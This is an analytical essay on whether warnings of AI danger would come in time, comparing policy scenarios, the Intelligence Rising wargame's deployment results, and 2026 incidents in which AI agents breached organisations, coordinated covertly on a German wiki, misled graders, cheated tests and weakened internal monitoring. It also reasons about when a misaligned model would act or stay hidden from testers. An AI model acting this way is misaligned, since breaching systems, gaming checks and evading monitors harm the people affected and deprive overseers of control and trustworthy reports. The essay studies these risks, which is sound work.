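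Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that more information from researchers will not persuade people who are still unconvinced after two decades of warnings. The reader hoped that political will might appear suddenly, and said someone should have a plan ready in case it does. Plan A could also serve as that plan, for governments to take up after a warning event that it does not depict.

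A scenario can also branch on policy alone. *2028* is a pair of scenarios about which country leads in AI. In the first, American policymakers tighten controls on chip exports and keep their country's advantage in computing power. Their choice depends on what they think of China and requires no sign that an AI is dangerous.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | What happens | Who learns first | Who decides | How long they have | What follows |
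|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Tests suggest that a model is scheming | The company's safety researchers | A committee of executives and officials | About three months | Takeover by AI, or a short slowdown and an aligned AI |
| Diplomacy | Nova copies itself and commits fraud | A forensics non-profit | The US President, then a summit | No deadline in the story | Joint research and limits on releases, with mixed results |
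| Take-off, 2027 | Models behave suspiciously well | A few company researchers | Company executives | At most about four years | Nothing changes |
| Take-off, 2029 | Terrorists release an engineered virus | Intelligence agencies | Governments | At most about two and a half years | Controls on biology, none described on AI |
| Plateau, "Decentralised Mayhem" | Hackers use a model without safeguards | The group that removed the safeguards | The US, the EU and China | None, once the weights are public | Bans on open publication |
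| Arms Race | China steals model weights | American intelligence | National security officials | Over a year before the Taiwan crisis | Retaliation, then war or an uneasy truce |
| CIGI scenarios | No specific event | Nobody | Left open | None once a rogue ASI exists | Recommendations for governments |
| AI 2040: Plan A | No specific event in the published accounts | The public, gradually | American voters and the US and Chinese governments | Until about 2030 | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

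The times for Take-off are measured up to the AI takeover in "Loss of Control". The actual time to respond may be much shorter, because the AI systems do not act until they control critical infrastructure.

### Laboratory discoveries and public disasters

In these scenarios, a laboratory discovery usually reveals the danger, and a public disaster makes governments act.

In Diplomacy, an AI company reports in 2026, more than a year before the Nova affair, that one of its models had developed power-seeking tendencies and nearly copied itself to an outside server. Specialists are alarmed, and American, European and Chinese researchers start working together more closely. Policymakers pay little attention because the results are hard to understand, but after Nova they begin to take the same research seriously. In AI 2027, a single document influences both specialists and policymakers because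 the laboratory findings are leaked to the public.

A discovery can have a modest effect without publicity or a summit if an institution already exists to receive it. Around New Year 2027, FrontierAI lets a US government testing centre examine its new model, Nova, and the centre finds that it could speed up work on dangerous pathogens. FrontierAI agrees to delay the release, and the centre doesn't approve Nova until September.

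### Cooperation or a harder race

Whether a warning leads to cooperation depends largely on whom people blame. When Nova commits fraud by itself, governments have a common problem. When Chinese spies steal a model, the US retaliates. When terrorists use AI to make a virus, governments target the means of making viruses. The hacking wave in Plateau leads the major powers to pass matching laws, but they often ignore attacks on their rivals.

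Some responses also help the companies that were already strongest. In the summary of Big AI, crises over deepfakes push the US towards restricting open models, and a few firms with closed models then consolidate their control. In Plateau, the industry whose open models caused the trouble also sells small businesses protection against it.

The pattern of blame is plausible, but the number of scenarios that share it is weak evidence for it, because the writers know one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations says in its account of its method that its team exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 team and drew on an earlier story by Kokotajlo. This influence may be why the misaligned AIs in "Loss of Control" negotiate a joint successor to serve all their goals, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both projects.

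### What is lost without an event

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether at least 20 countries or regions have signed a binding safety agreement. The team reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to a handful of stories. None of the questions is about whether a warning event has occurred. The team set aside public backlash as an "upstream" cause that makes an agreement more likely. It also set aside the possibility that a company crosses one of its own safety limits without adequate protection, partly because the team was unsure whether the company would stop.

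A list of conditions like this can describe a world with an agreement and a world without one. To explain how the agreement comes about, the writers had to invent an event like Nova, and readers can then question whether a fraud of $140,000 would bring presidents to a summit. The CIGI scenarios explain less, so there is less to question. In the one where AI is close to matching humans, unreliable systems have caused local catastrophes in some countries, and people increasingly want governments to prevent anything more powerful. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not say whether the catastrophes led to those demands or whether any government met them.

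The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a chart that scores a future on six axes, high on capability and low on security and cooperation. Such a chart can show that safety suffers in a race, but not who might have noticed in time or what they would have had to give up to stop.

For some dangers, though, a scenario that branches on a warning event would be misleading. In Big AI's ending "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies become so important to the economy that the EU weakens its own regulations when they threaten to withdraw their services. American states then face the same threat. Elections continue and most people like the products. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a similar process, in which competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI until humans have little economic or political influence. Each step may look sensible to the person taking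 it, and a government that waited for an alarming incident might never see one.

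## How the game Intelligence Rising handles crises and safety decisions

In Intelligence Rising, players rather than scenario writers decide how to respond to a warning, and they do so under time pressure and against opponents with other goals. The game's facilitators looked for patterns in 43 sessions. In almost every session, when a team was about to deploy the most powerful AI in the game, the facilitator asked whether it wanted to wait because the system might be unsafe, and no team waited. The game's rules help explain why, but they also limit what the result can show about real companies and governments.

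### What happens in a turn

A session usually takes about four hours and has four to twelve players, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin conceived the game. Players act as elected officials and their AI advisers, or as chief executives and their teams. Each turn represents two years, and many games cover ten to fourteen years, or five to seven turns.

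The standard version has four teams. Two play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft on one side and Tencent or Baidu on the other. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft power for persuasion, hard power for military force, and cyber power for hacking and defending against hackers. It also has research capacity, a single quantity that stands for researchers, data and computing power.

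Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a turn that runs roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate. They can make deals, share plans or mislead one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These are open-ended, so a government might pay for safety research, subsidise chip factories or try to nationalise a company.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among AI projects.
4. Each team decides whether to keep any of these moves secret.
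5. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, using judgement and sometimes dice, and describes how the world has changed. Teams learn the results of their secret moves in private.

Suppose the American government uses one action for safety research and the other for winning an election. China secretly tries to break into Alphabet's servers, while Alphabet secretly assigns most of its researchers to a more powerful model. If the break-in succeeds, the Chinese players learn what Alphabet is building, but the American players still know nothing about it. China cannot act on the discovery until the next turn, two years later in the game. If Alphabet finishes the model on that turn, China has one chance to respond.

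Players are limited to two policy actions, so they must choose which issues to address. A government that uses one on an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety. The United States holds elections every two turns, and the facilitator decides them by rolling dice, taking into account conditions such as unemployment and foreign interference.

Research follows a technology tree, a diagram that shows which advances players must make before they can attempt others. The tree has two lanes, one for language and AI models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Both have four levels, and research at the highest can produce radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. RTAI can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or comprehensive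 AI services. In this game, AGI means a system that pursues goals as an agent. Comprehensive AI services are a broad collection of more specialised systems that together can do much the same work.

### Concerns, stability and treaties

Most problems in a game start with "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI applications that the designers wrote in advance. For example, if a company sells a product that automates office work, the facilitator might introduce mass unemployment as a concern, and the governments could spend actions on reducing it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and produce concerns unless governments regulate early or prepare.

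A concern can serve as a warning event, but mass unemployment or disinformation reveals little about misalignment. A government could therefore handle concerns competently throughout the game and still know little about the danger at the end of the technology tree.

The facilitator also keeps a score for global stability. In the course of play Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, it starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of unaddressed concerns and hostile moves between the United States and China. An earlier version of the game had a similar score called "world chaos", which Avin and colleagues used to represent several side effects of AI, including the possibility that excitement about the technology would distract governments from inequality and climate change.

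The fall from 7 to 2 or 3 shows that players, given the game's rules and two actions per turn, rarely keep up. It isn't a forecast of how much AI will destabilise the world, because the designers chose the concerns and the facilitators decide how far each event moves the score.

If the teams agree to slow down or to develop RTAI together, the facilitator can use an optional rule called the defection check. The facilitator asks each party privately whether it will keep the agreement or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put more effort into verification (ways of checking that everyone complies). In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

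Few games produce such an agreement, and when one does, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defects. The rule may encourage some of this cheating, because the facilitator asks every party whether it wants to defect. This gives the idea to players who might not have considered it, and they don't have to plan how to do it. Real governments would have to organise a secret programme and keep many people quiet, but they would also have more time to find weaknesses in the treaty.

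### The final safety roll

When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach RTAI on the last turn, sometimes because one has published a breakthrough that the others can use. Each team then gets a separate roll. If any system is unsafe, the story ends badly for everyone.

Under this rule, a good ending becomes less likely as more teams deploy. Suppose each team's system has a 0.7 probability of being safe, an invented figure equivalent to seven safe faces on a ten-sided die. The probability of a good ending is then 0.70 with one team, 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and about 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) with three. The table also includes a more careful world, where each system has a 0.9 probability of being safe, also an invented figure.

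| Teams that deploy | All safe, if each has a 0.7 chance | All safe, if each has a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Two | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Three | 0.34 | 0.73 |

Three careful teams do only slightly better than one careless team. A team that becomes careful alone also achieves little. If three teams each deploy a system with a 0.7 chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 0.34. If one of them waits until its system reaches 0.9, the chance rises to 0.44, and that team may have given up victory for the ten-point gain. If all three wait, the chance rises by 39 points, to 0.73.

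The calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, as separate dice rolls do, but real systems might not. If three companies used the same safety method and it worked either for all of them or for none, the probability of a good ending would stay at 0.70 however many of them deployed. Theft would have a similar effect, since a stolen copy probably has the same faults as the original. Failures would be closer to independent if companies kept their safety research secret.

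Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the ending typically still depends on a dice roll even when the parties have agreed to go slowly until they can verify safety and nobody has cheated. The roll then represents the remaining uncertainty about whether governments can control the technology together and whether researchers can find a reliable way to make it safe. Facilitators also differed in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, so the same precautions might have led to better odds in one game than in another.

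### How the facilitators studied their own games

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, released in 2024 and published in the journal *Futures* in 2025, covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one of these facilitators.

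After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form about who played, what happened in the early, middle and late stages, and how prominent 11 themes were, including espionage and agreements between states. Facilitators completed forms for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for the client for about a quarter of the games.

Alexander Saeri, the fourth author, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each of the other three a summary of their own forms to refresh their memories. They then separately listed what they had learned, and Saeri led a session to sort the answers into groups. Each facilitator could therefore form a view before hearing the others, but they had been exchanging lessons for years.

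The result is a structured account of what three people remember. Most of its findings are that something happened "often", "usually" or "in a few games", without a count. A claim that something never happened is easier to interpret, because a single remembered exception would disprove it, and a facilitator would find it hard to forget the only team that had ever refused to deploy.

### Governments that respond late

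Government players mostly dealt with problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on disinformation, data governance or autonomous weapons even when companies were pursuing RTAI or trying to automate a large share of all jobs. Government players also struggled to come up with effective policies. AI became the deciding issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end.

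In some games, governments took strong measures on AI safety in the first turns and then moved on to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer that real governments might also become complacent after an initial effort, and might return to the subject only after a warning shot. They advise governments to act before a warning shot, because good governance may be difficult to build after one.

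The rules contribute to this pattern. The designers assumed that companies would move faster than passive governments, and gave each government two actions every two years. A real government has many departments that can work on disinformation and advanced AI at the same time. Still, many players kept using their limited actions on earlier problems even though they knew more powerful AI was coming. That choice is better evidence of how people behave than the falling stability score, which depends more directly on the rules.

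Avin and colleagues offer some evidence, from a small number of early games, about what a crisis changes. Players found it easier to make agreements when they recognised a common threat, for example after a major accident or when an unsafe technology was nearly complete. They sometimes excused earlier espionage and sabotage once they saw a reason to cooperate. But in almost all games, players kept investing as much as they could in more advanced AI, even after previous advances had proved risky or destabilising.

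An accident might therefore start negotiations without persuading people to stop. That would fit the later games, in which treaties were rare and the parties often cheated. It would also mean that people can agree about the danger, the second step of the chain, and still fail to slow down, the third step.

### Treaties and attacks in the last minutes

Races often ended in hurried negotiations between the American and Chinese blocs, who usually failed to agree on terms. When the teams did draft a last-minute agreement, defections often led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the game's closing minutes. The best endings came when players recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strong verification.

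The team in second place sometimes attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying RTAI. For example, China and Tencent might learn through espionage that Alphabet was close to RTAI and launch a joint cyberattack. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. They reasoned that whoever controlled RTAI could threaten the survival of every other state, so an attack seemed justified. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these games made them considerably more worried about war.

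One group at the CIGI workshop had feared that a breakthrough would provoke this kind of attack. In the game, military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers, interrupted safety work and gave everyone a reason to deploy quickly. In several games, a team's thorough safety work came to nothing because a rival state started a conflict over whose values the new AI would spread.

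Theft could also change the ending. If a rival had copied the leader's research, both teams could deploy, and both would have to roll.

American players almost never used the Defense Production Act, the law the President uses in AI 2027's slowdown ending to take computing power from trailing companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think companies avoided this because they were so rich and influential late in the game. The rules also favoured the companies. When an American government tried to nationalise one, the facilitator might add a check for opposition in Congress or let the company fight it in court. Chinese players could nationalise a company more easily. The difference may be realistic, but it reflects what the facilitators already believed about the two countries.

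### No team chose to wait

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in the games they observed delayed deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay. Many of these players knew about AI risk, and some had spent the game lecturing others about it. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety.

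Companies in the game often told governments how important safety was but put most of their research capacity into making AI more powerful. As RTAI came within reach, they rushed to complete the missing safety research or tried to persuade governments to pay for it.

Some players did pause AI development before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services, which gave them time to check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that such pauses frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe, although they consider this degree of caution "perhaps less realistic".

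A team loses less by pausing early than by pausing late. Early in the game, nobody is about to win, rivals have more work to do before they can take advantage of a pause, and there are turns left to use the extra time. By the time of deployment, all of these conditions have changed. The same player might therefore support a pause on turn three and refuse one on turn six without having become less worried about AI.

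The better outcomes after early pauses are weak evidence that slowing down works in reality, because the facilitators decided how much safer a pause made a system.

### Why the players may have refused

The game ends soon after deployment, so a team that waits has little time to benefit, whereas a real company that delayed for six months could use the results of its research for years. Players also risk no real deaths if a roll goes badly, and delaying may only postpone the end of a four-hour session when everyone probably wants to know what happens.

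If waiting takes a full turn, it also gives rivals two more years to steal the system, attack its owner or deploy their own. In the earlier example with three teams, a single team's patience raised the chance of a good ending only from 0.34 to 0.44. A player who understood these odds might deploy at once, especially if waiting would let a less careful rival win. That would be a sensible response to a bad situation, and would not show that the player had ignored the danger.

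The current rules give each team conditions for victory but also set conditions under which everybody loses, so players have some reason to be careful. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain tends to be another's loss. A player who wants to win has to treat a shared disaster as a risk worth taking, much as a company in a real race might. The game may exaggerate this temptation because winning is the main reward for players.

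Players also had to act as they thought a chief executive or president would. Someone who would have waited might still deploy because they expected a real executive to do so. In that case, the result partly measures what people interested in AI risk believe about AI companies. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Babcock and others in which people interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. If playing a chief executive makes a system look safer, real executives may make the same mistake, and they have far more at stake in their careers.

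Another difference between the game and AI 2027 is that the committee in AI 2027 votes after researchers have found signs of deception and a newspaper has published them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the facilitator offered players the choice to delay, but don't connect the offer to a particular accident or test result. Players may therefore have been responding to a general risk they had known about since the first turn. A new discovery about their own system might have changed more minds.

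### Who played, and who kept the score

In at least 39 of the 43 games, some of the players worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Such players were the majority in at least 25 games. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The other groups included think tanks, university courses, students, insurance companies and four groups from AI companies. Most players lived in Europe or North America, and 21 games took place in the United Kingdom.

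This selection probably strengthens the finding in one respect, because if people who worry about AI risk still deploy, there is little reason to expect more caution from people who don't. But few of the players had run a large company or a government, so most had no experience of the legal duties, colleagues and public pressure that might hold a real leader back. Real companies also don't have to follow the game's rules, and some paused training or testing over safety in 2026.

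Players may also have portrayed other countries inaccurately. Those playing China usually behaved at least as responsibly as those playing the United States, and games in which China "won" often had fewer safety risks. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that their mostly Western players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even confident players may have been inaccurate. American players also had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), Gruetzemacher said that races in the game were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, so a poor portrayal of one president could alter the rest of a session.

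The paper's limitations section stresses how much depended on three people, who helped design the game, facilitated it, supplied the evidence and wrote the paper. They were similar in age, gender and academic background. Clients paid for some of the sessions. A facilitator who expected teams to deploy could have unintentionally made the offer to delay sound unattractive.

If facilitators made the offer in 40 independent games and every team refused, the results would fit any acceptance rate from zero to about 7%, because at a 7% rate, 40 straight refusals would still happen about one time in 20. But the games shared rules, facilitators and social circles. If they were worth only ten independent tests, rates up to about 26% would fit. Both ranges would apply only to this kind of player in this game.

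The game also simplifies the industry by concentrating on large companies and bringing in start-ups only as sudden events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups have led the development of the most innovative AI. More companies would mean more decisions about whether to wait, and a single reckless company might be enough to cause a bad ending. The designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, and later found that this pace had been surprisingly accurate.

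Given these objections, the finding is moderate evidence that people who understand the risk may still refuse to wait if they are about to win, expect rivals to continue and have no agreement they can trust. It gives little guidance on what they would do after an alarming discovery or several years before the finish.

### The policy tree and the player surveys

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their analysis, so the 43 games they analyzed can't show whether it changes how people play.

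Comparing the older version of the game with the one that gives players a tree of possible policies could help to explain why governments in the game respond so late. Players in the older version often struggled to think of useful regulations. If the tree led them to act earlier, a lack of ideas would have been a large part of the problem. If they still concentrated on elections and national advantage, more policy research alone would be unlikely to help. The comparison would be most informative if the same facilitators ran both versions with similar groups.

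CSER says the team also evaluates the game through surveys before and after play, observation during the session and the facilitator's assessment, but it gives no results on its page. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer only impressions of how players changed. Many seemed to find dramatic technological change easier to imagine, become less confident in their plans and take cybersecurity more seriously. The team planned to publish the surveys and interviews separately.

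Such surveys could show whether the game makes people worry more about AI, but many of the players who refused to wait were already worried. It would be more useful to ask each deploying team how likely it thought disaster was, whether it expected its rivals to wait, and what evidence would have changed its decision. A facilitator could then offer the same choice again with one condition changed, such as a verified promise that every other team would also stop. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other groups to design and run AI role-plays so that researchers can compare the results. Exercises by RAND and the AI Futures Project already provide some material for that comparison.

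## Will evidence of danger appear in time?

Researchers disagree about whether a dangerous AI system would show signs of danger early. Some expect weaker systems to misbehave visibly and fail long before any system can do irreversible harm. Others expect a system that can do such harm to hide its aims until people can no longer easily stop it. The vote in AI 2027 takes place only because Agent-4's developers notice something wrong while they still control it. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how quickly real companies notice such problems.

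### The case for early failures

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, gives two reasons to expect visible failures. First, developers often retrain and replace their models. A model with its own goals may expect this to happen before it is strong enough to achieve them, so it might make a clumsy attempt while it still can. Second, AI systems have uneven abilities, so a system that is excellent at hacking could still misjudge whether anyone is watching.

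The LessWrong post *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* explains why a model might act even when it is unlikely to succeed. The model's developers may discard it after testing, and more capable successors are unlikely to share its particular goals. Success could also be worth so much to the model that even a small chance justifies trying.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model would be certain to succeed after four more rounds of retraining, but each round has a 50% chance of changing its goals. The chance that its current goals survive all four rounds is about 6% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If an attempt today has a 10% chance of success, the model is more likely to achieve its current goals by acting now. Nine out of ten such attempts would fail, and people would probably see the failures.

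The reasoning reverses if the model expects its successors to share its goals. The LessWrong post acknowledges that a weak model could then, in effect, cooperate with later ones. It could do this by staying quiet, much as Agent-4 does while designing Agent-5.

Having many systems in use also seems to make early failures more likely. If 1,000 systems each had a 0.5% chance of acting too soon, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. But many of those systems would be copies of the same model. Copies tend to make the same judgement in the same situation, so if one decides to wait, the others probably will too.

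### The case for silence

The opposing argument applies even if AI abilities improve gradually. It separates three skills: seizing power, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt to seize power would succeed. If a system becomes good at deception and judgement first, it has no reason to try to seize power until it expects to win, so the first serious attempt that people see will probably succeed. *Preparing for a warning shot*, which disputes this view, summarises its implication for safety work as "by the time you get evidence, it's already over."

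Carlsmith's view, that warning signs may become rarer as systems improve, is milder because it doesn't rule them out.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the order in which AI systems will gain skills. Uneven abilities don't favour either side, because a system could learn to recognise a test before or after it learns to break into a bank. Frequent retraining is a better reason to expect early attempts, but only from systems that plan ahead and try to preserve their goals.

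A warning that comes early enough to be useful may also look too feeble to worry anyone. The essayist Gwern writes that an attempt by a weak system will seem "amateurish, incompetent, and perhaps even adorable", like a threat from a small child. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into decent people, but there is no such assurance about AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), researcher Mariami similarly observes that people often dismiss the misbehaviour of current products as "glitches".

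Kokotajlo and colleagues expected striking public failures to become rarer. In their scenario, by late 2025 no product misbehaves as badly as some did in 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini, which told a user to die. The fictional company's alignment team cannot tell whether its models have improved or have only learned to behave well where someone checks. The real incidents of 2026 were more serious than the earlier ones, but most happened during training or testing, where customers could not see them.

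### Why silence is weak comfort

If both sides are right about some systems, the absence of a warning is hard to interpret. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of dangerous AI, and testers catch the first kind 80% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time.

Out of 200 such systems, 100 of each kind, testers catch 80 of the easily caught kind and 10 of the other. The probability that a caught system is of the easily caught kind is therefore 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Testers miss 20 of the easily caught kind and 90 of the other, so the probability that a missed system is of the easily caught kind is 20 out of 110, or 0.18.

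The example so far assumes that every system is dangerous. If we add 200 harmless systems, half of the 400 systems are dangerous before testing. We also assume, for simplicity, that testers never raise a false alarm. The next table shows how the share of dangerous systems among those that pass the test depends on which kinds exist.

| Dangerous systems | Share dangerous before the test | Share dangerous among those that pass |
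|---|---|---|
| All easily caught | 50% | 17% |
| Half of each kind | 50% | 35% |
| All hard to catch | 50% | 47% |

Passing the tests is good evidence of safety only if most dangerous systems would fail them. In the middle row, passing lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 35%, and most of the remaining danger comes from the kind that tests usually miss.

Repeating the test may not help much. If each test had an independent 10% chance of catching a dangerous system, ten tests would catch it about 65% of the time. But if testers miss the system because it recognises tests, the second test will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

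Worlds that receive a warning therefore differ from worlds that don't. Both endings of AI 2027 come after a system is caught, so they resemble the 90 caught systems in the example, most of which were easy to catch. Researchers who can see one kind of misbehaviour may also be better able to check whether they have fixed it. If so, a successful response after a warning would be weak evidence about worlds where the danger is harder to see, and in many of those worlds the committee would never meet.

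### What people detected in 2026

The 2026 incidents provide evidence about detection, but only for misbehaviour that someone eventually found. In the table, "outsiders" means people other than the developer or tester responsible for the system.

| What happened | When | Who found it, and when | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | 30 July |
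| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | About two months, into June | Wiki moderators were deleting pages by June; outside researchers later traced the activity | September, through Reuters |
| A Google model entered three companies' systems during tests | May | Google acknowledged it in September | September |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in mid-August | Government 10 September, public 24 September |
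| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Attack 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July |
| A Meta model breached another company during a test | Before August | The press reported it and Meta confirmed it | August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organisations in UK government tests | Before August | The testers | 5 August |
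| Two OpenAI agents weakened internal monitoring | 3 and 6 October | OpenAI | 20 October |
| About 40 agents in an outside experiment probed Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI | Press reports on 16 November |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The agents reached Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access two days later, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. After Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, after OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned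 that it already had.

OpenAI had seen signs much earlier. OpenAI writes in a technical report published in August that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided to let the test continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained control of an internal software service. Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

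The first internal observation therefore came about 55 days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. This supports people who expect early failures, since the evidence appeared repeatedly. But an engineer may see such evidence without it reaching anyone who can stop the project.

In the Medicare case, the Australian government's systems failed to detect the intrusion, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI found it only in mid-August, when the attack on Hugging Face led the company to review its models' earlier activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the intrusion and the notice to the government. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for roughly the first 58 of those days and was still investigating for the other 26. It has since said it should have shared its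 preliminary findings sooner.

The notice then went to a public inbox that officials checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. But an 84-day delay would use up almost all of the three months people have to respond in AI 2027's race ending. If takeoff were five times faster, they would have only about 18 days, which would run out before OpenAI had begun its review.

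The review also shows how much people had missed. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Some cases involved bypassed access controls, while others needed only a clean-up of a public web page. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, OpenAI might have begun looking much later. One well-publicised discovery can therefore lead to the disclosure of many smaller incidents, so a cluster of disclosures is a poor guide to when the behaviour began.

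The disclosures are not independent either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents in the weeks after the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates some of Anthropic's incidents to April. Google's, mentioned in The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, happened in May. Mint's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that one contractor, Irregular, oversaw tests behind incidents at all four companies, so their disclosures may partly reflect one firm's mistake.

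### Who tells outsiders

Some incidents became public because someone outside the company investigated. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective traced more than 15,000 edits on a little-used programming wiki to AI agents. The agents were sharing advice on how to cheat in tests. They stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks.

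According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI says that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment found in training or testing. No American law requires such a report. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the worst incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about the wiki but would not say when.

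Outside investigators can also miss incidents if the company decides what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Medicare intrusion and the wiki activity in June fell outside that week. In a letter to the company, US senator Blumenthal (2026) complained of reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

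The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, didn't have to wait for a company to report what it had found. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real people and organisations during AISI's own tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed two further cases on the same day. An independent tester can shorten the delay in reporting, although here AISI's tests also caused the incidents.

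### What kind of AI people caught

The agents in these incidents made little effort to hide. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions during the attack, and roughly half of the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI. There was some concealment, since one agent told the others how to continue when moderators deleted pages, but it was clumsy enough that volunteers could reconstruct it.

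OpenAI's investigation supports the same conclusion. Some models had tried to mislead the automated graders that scored their work, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The models also described their deceptions openly in their reasoning, which helped investigators find them afterwards. OpenAI says the automatic review system in its products, which was not running in the test environment, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

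These agents therefore resemble the easily caught kind in the worked example. They confirm that capable systems can misbehave carelessly and that companies can still overlook it for weeks. They provide almost no evidence about a system that plans to stay hidden, because such a system would be missing from the table.

In an even less subtle experiment in October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics test. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages and made more than 36,000 requests to a decoy, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4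 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. A target that detects an attack quickly may still not know which developer to warn.

### Can developers still read a model's reasoning?

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other AI systems to search this text for signs of deception or sabotage, which can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. This works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour and the model doesn't censor it.

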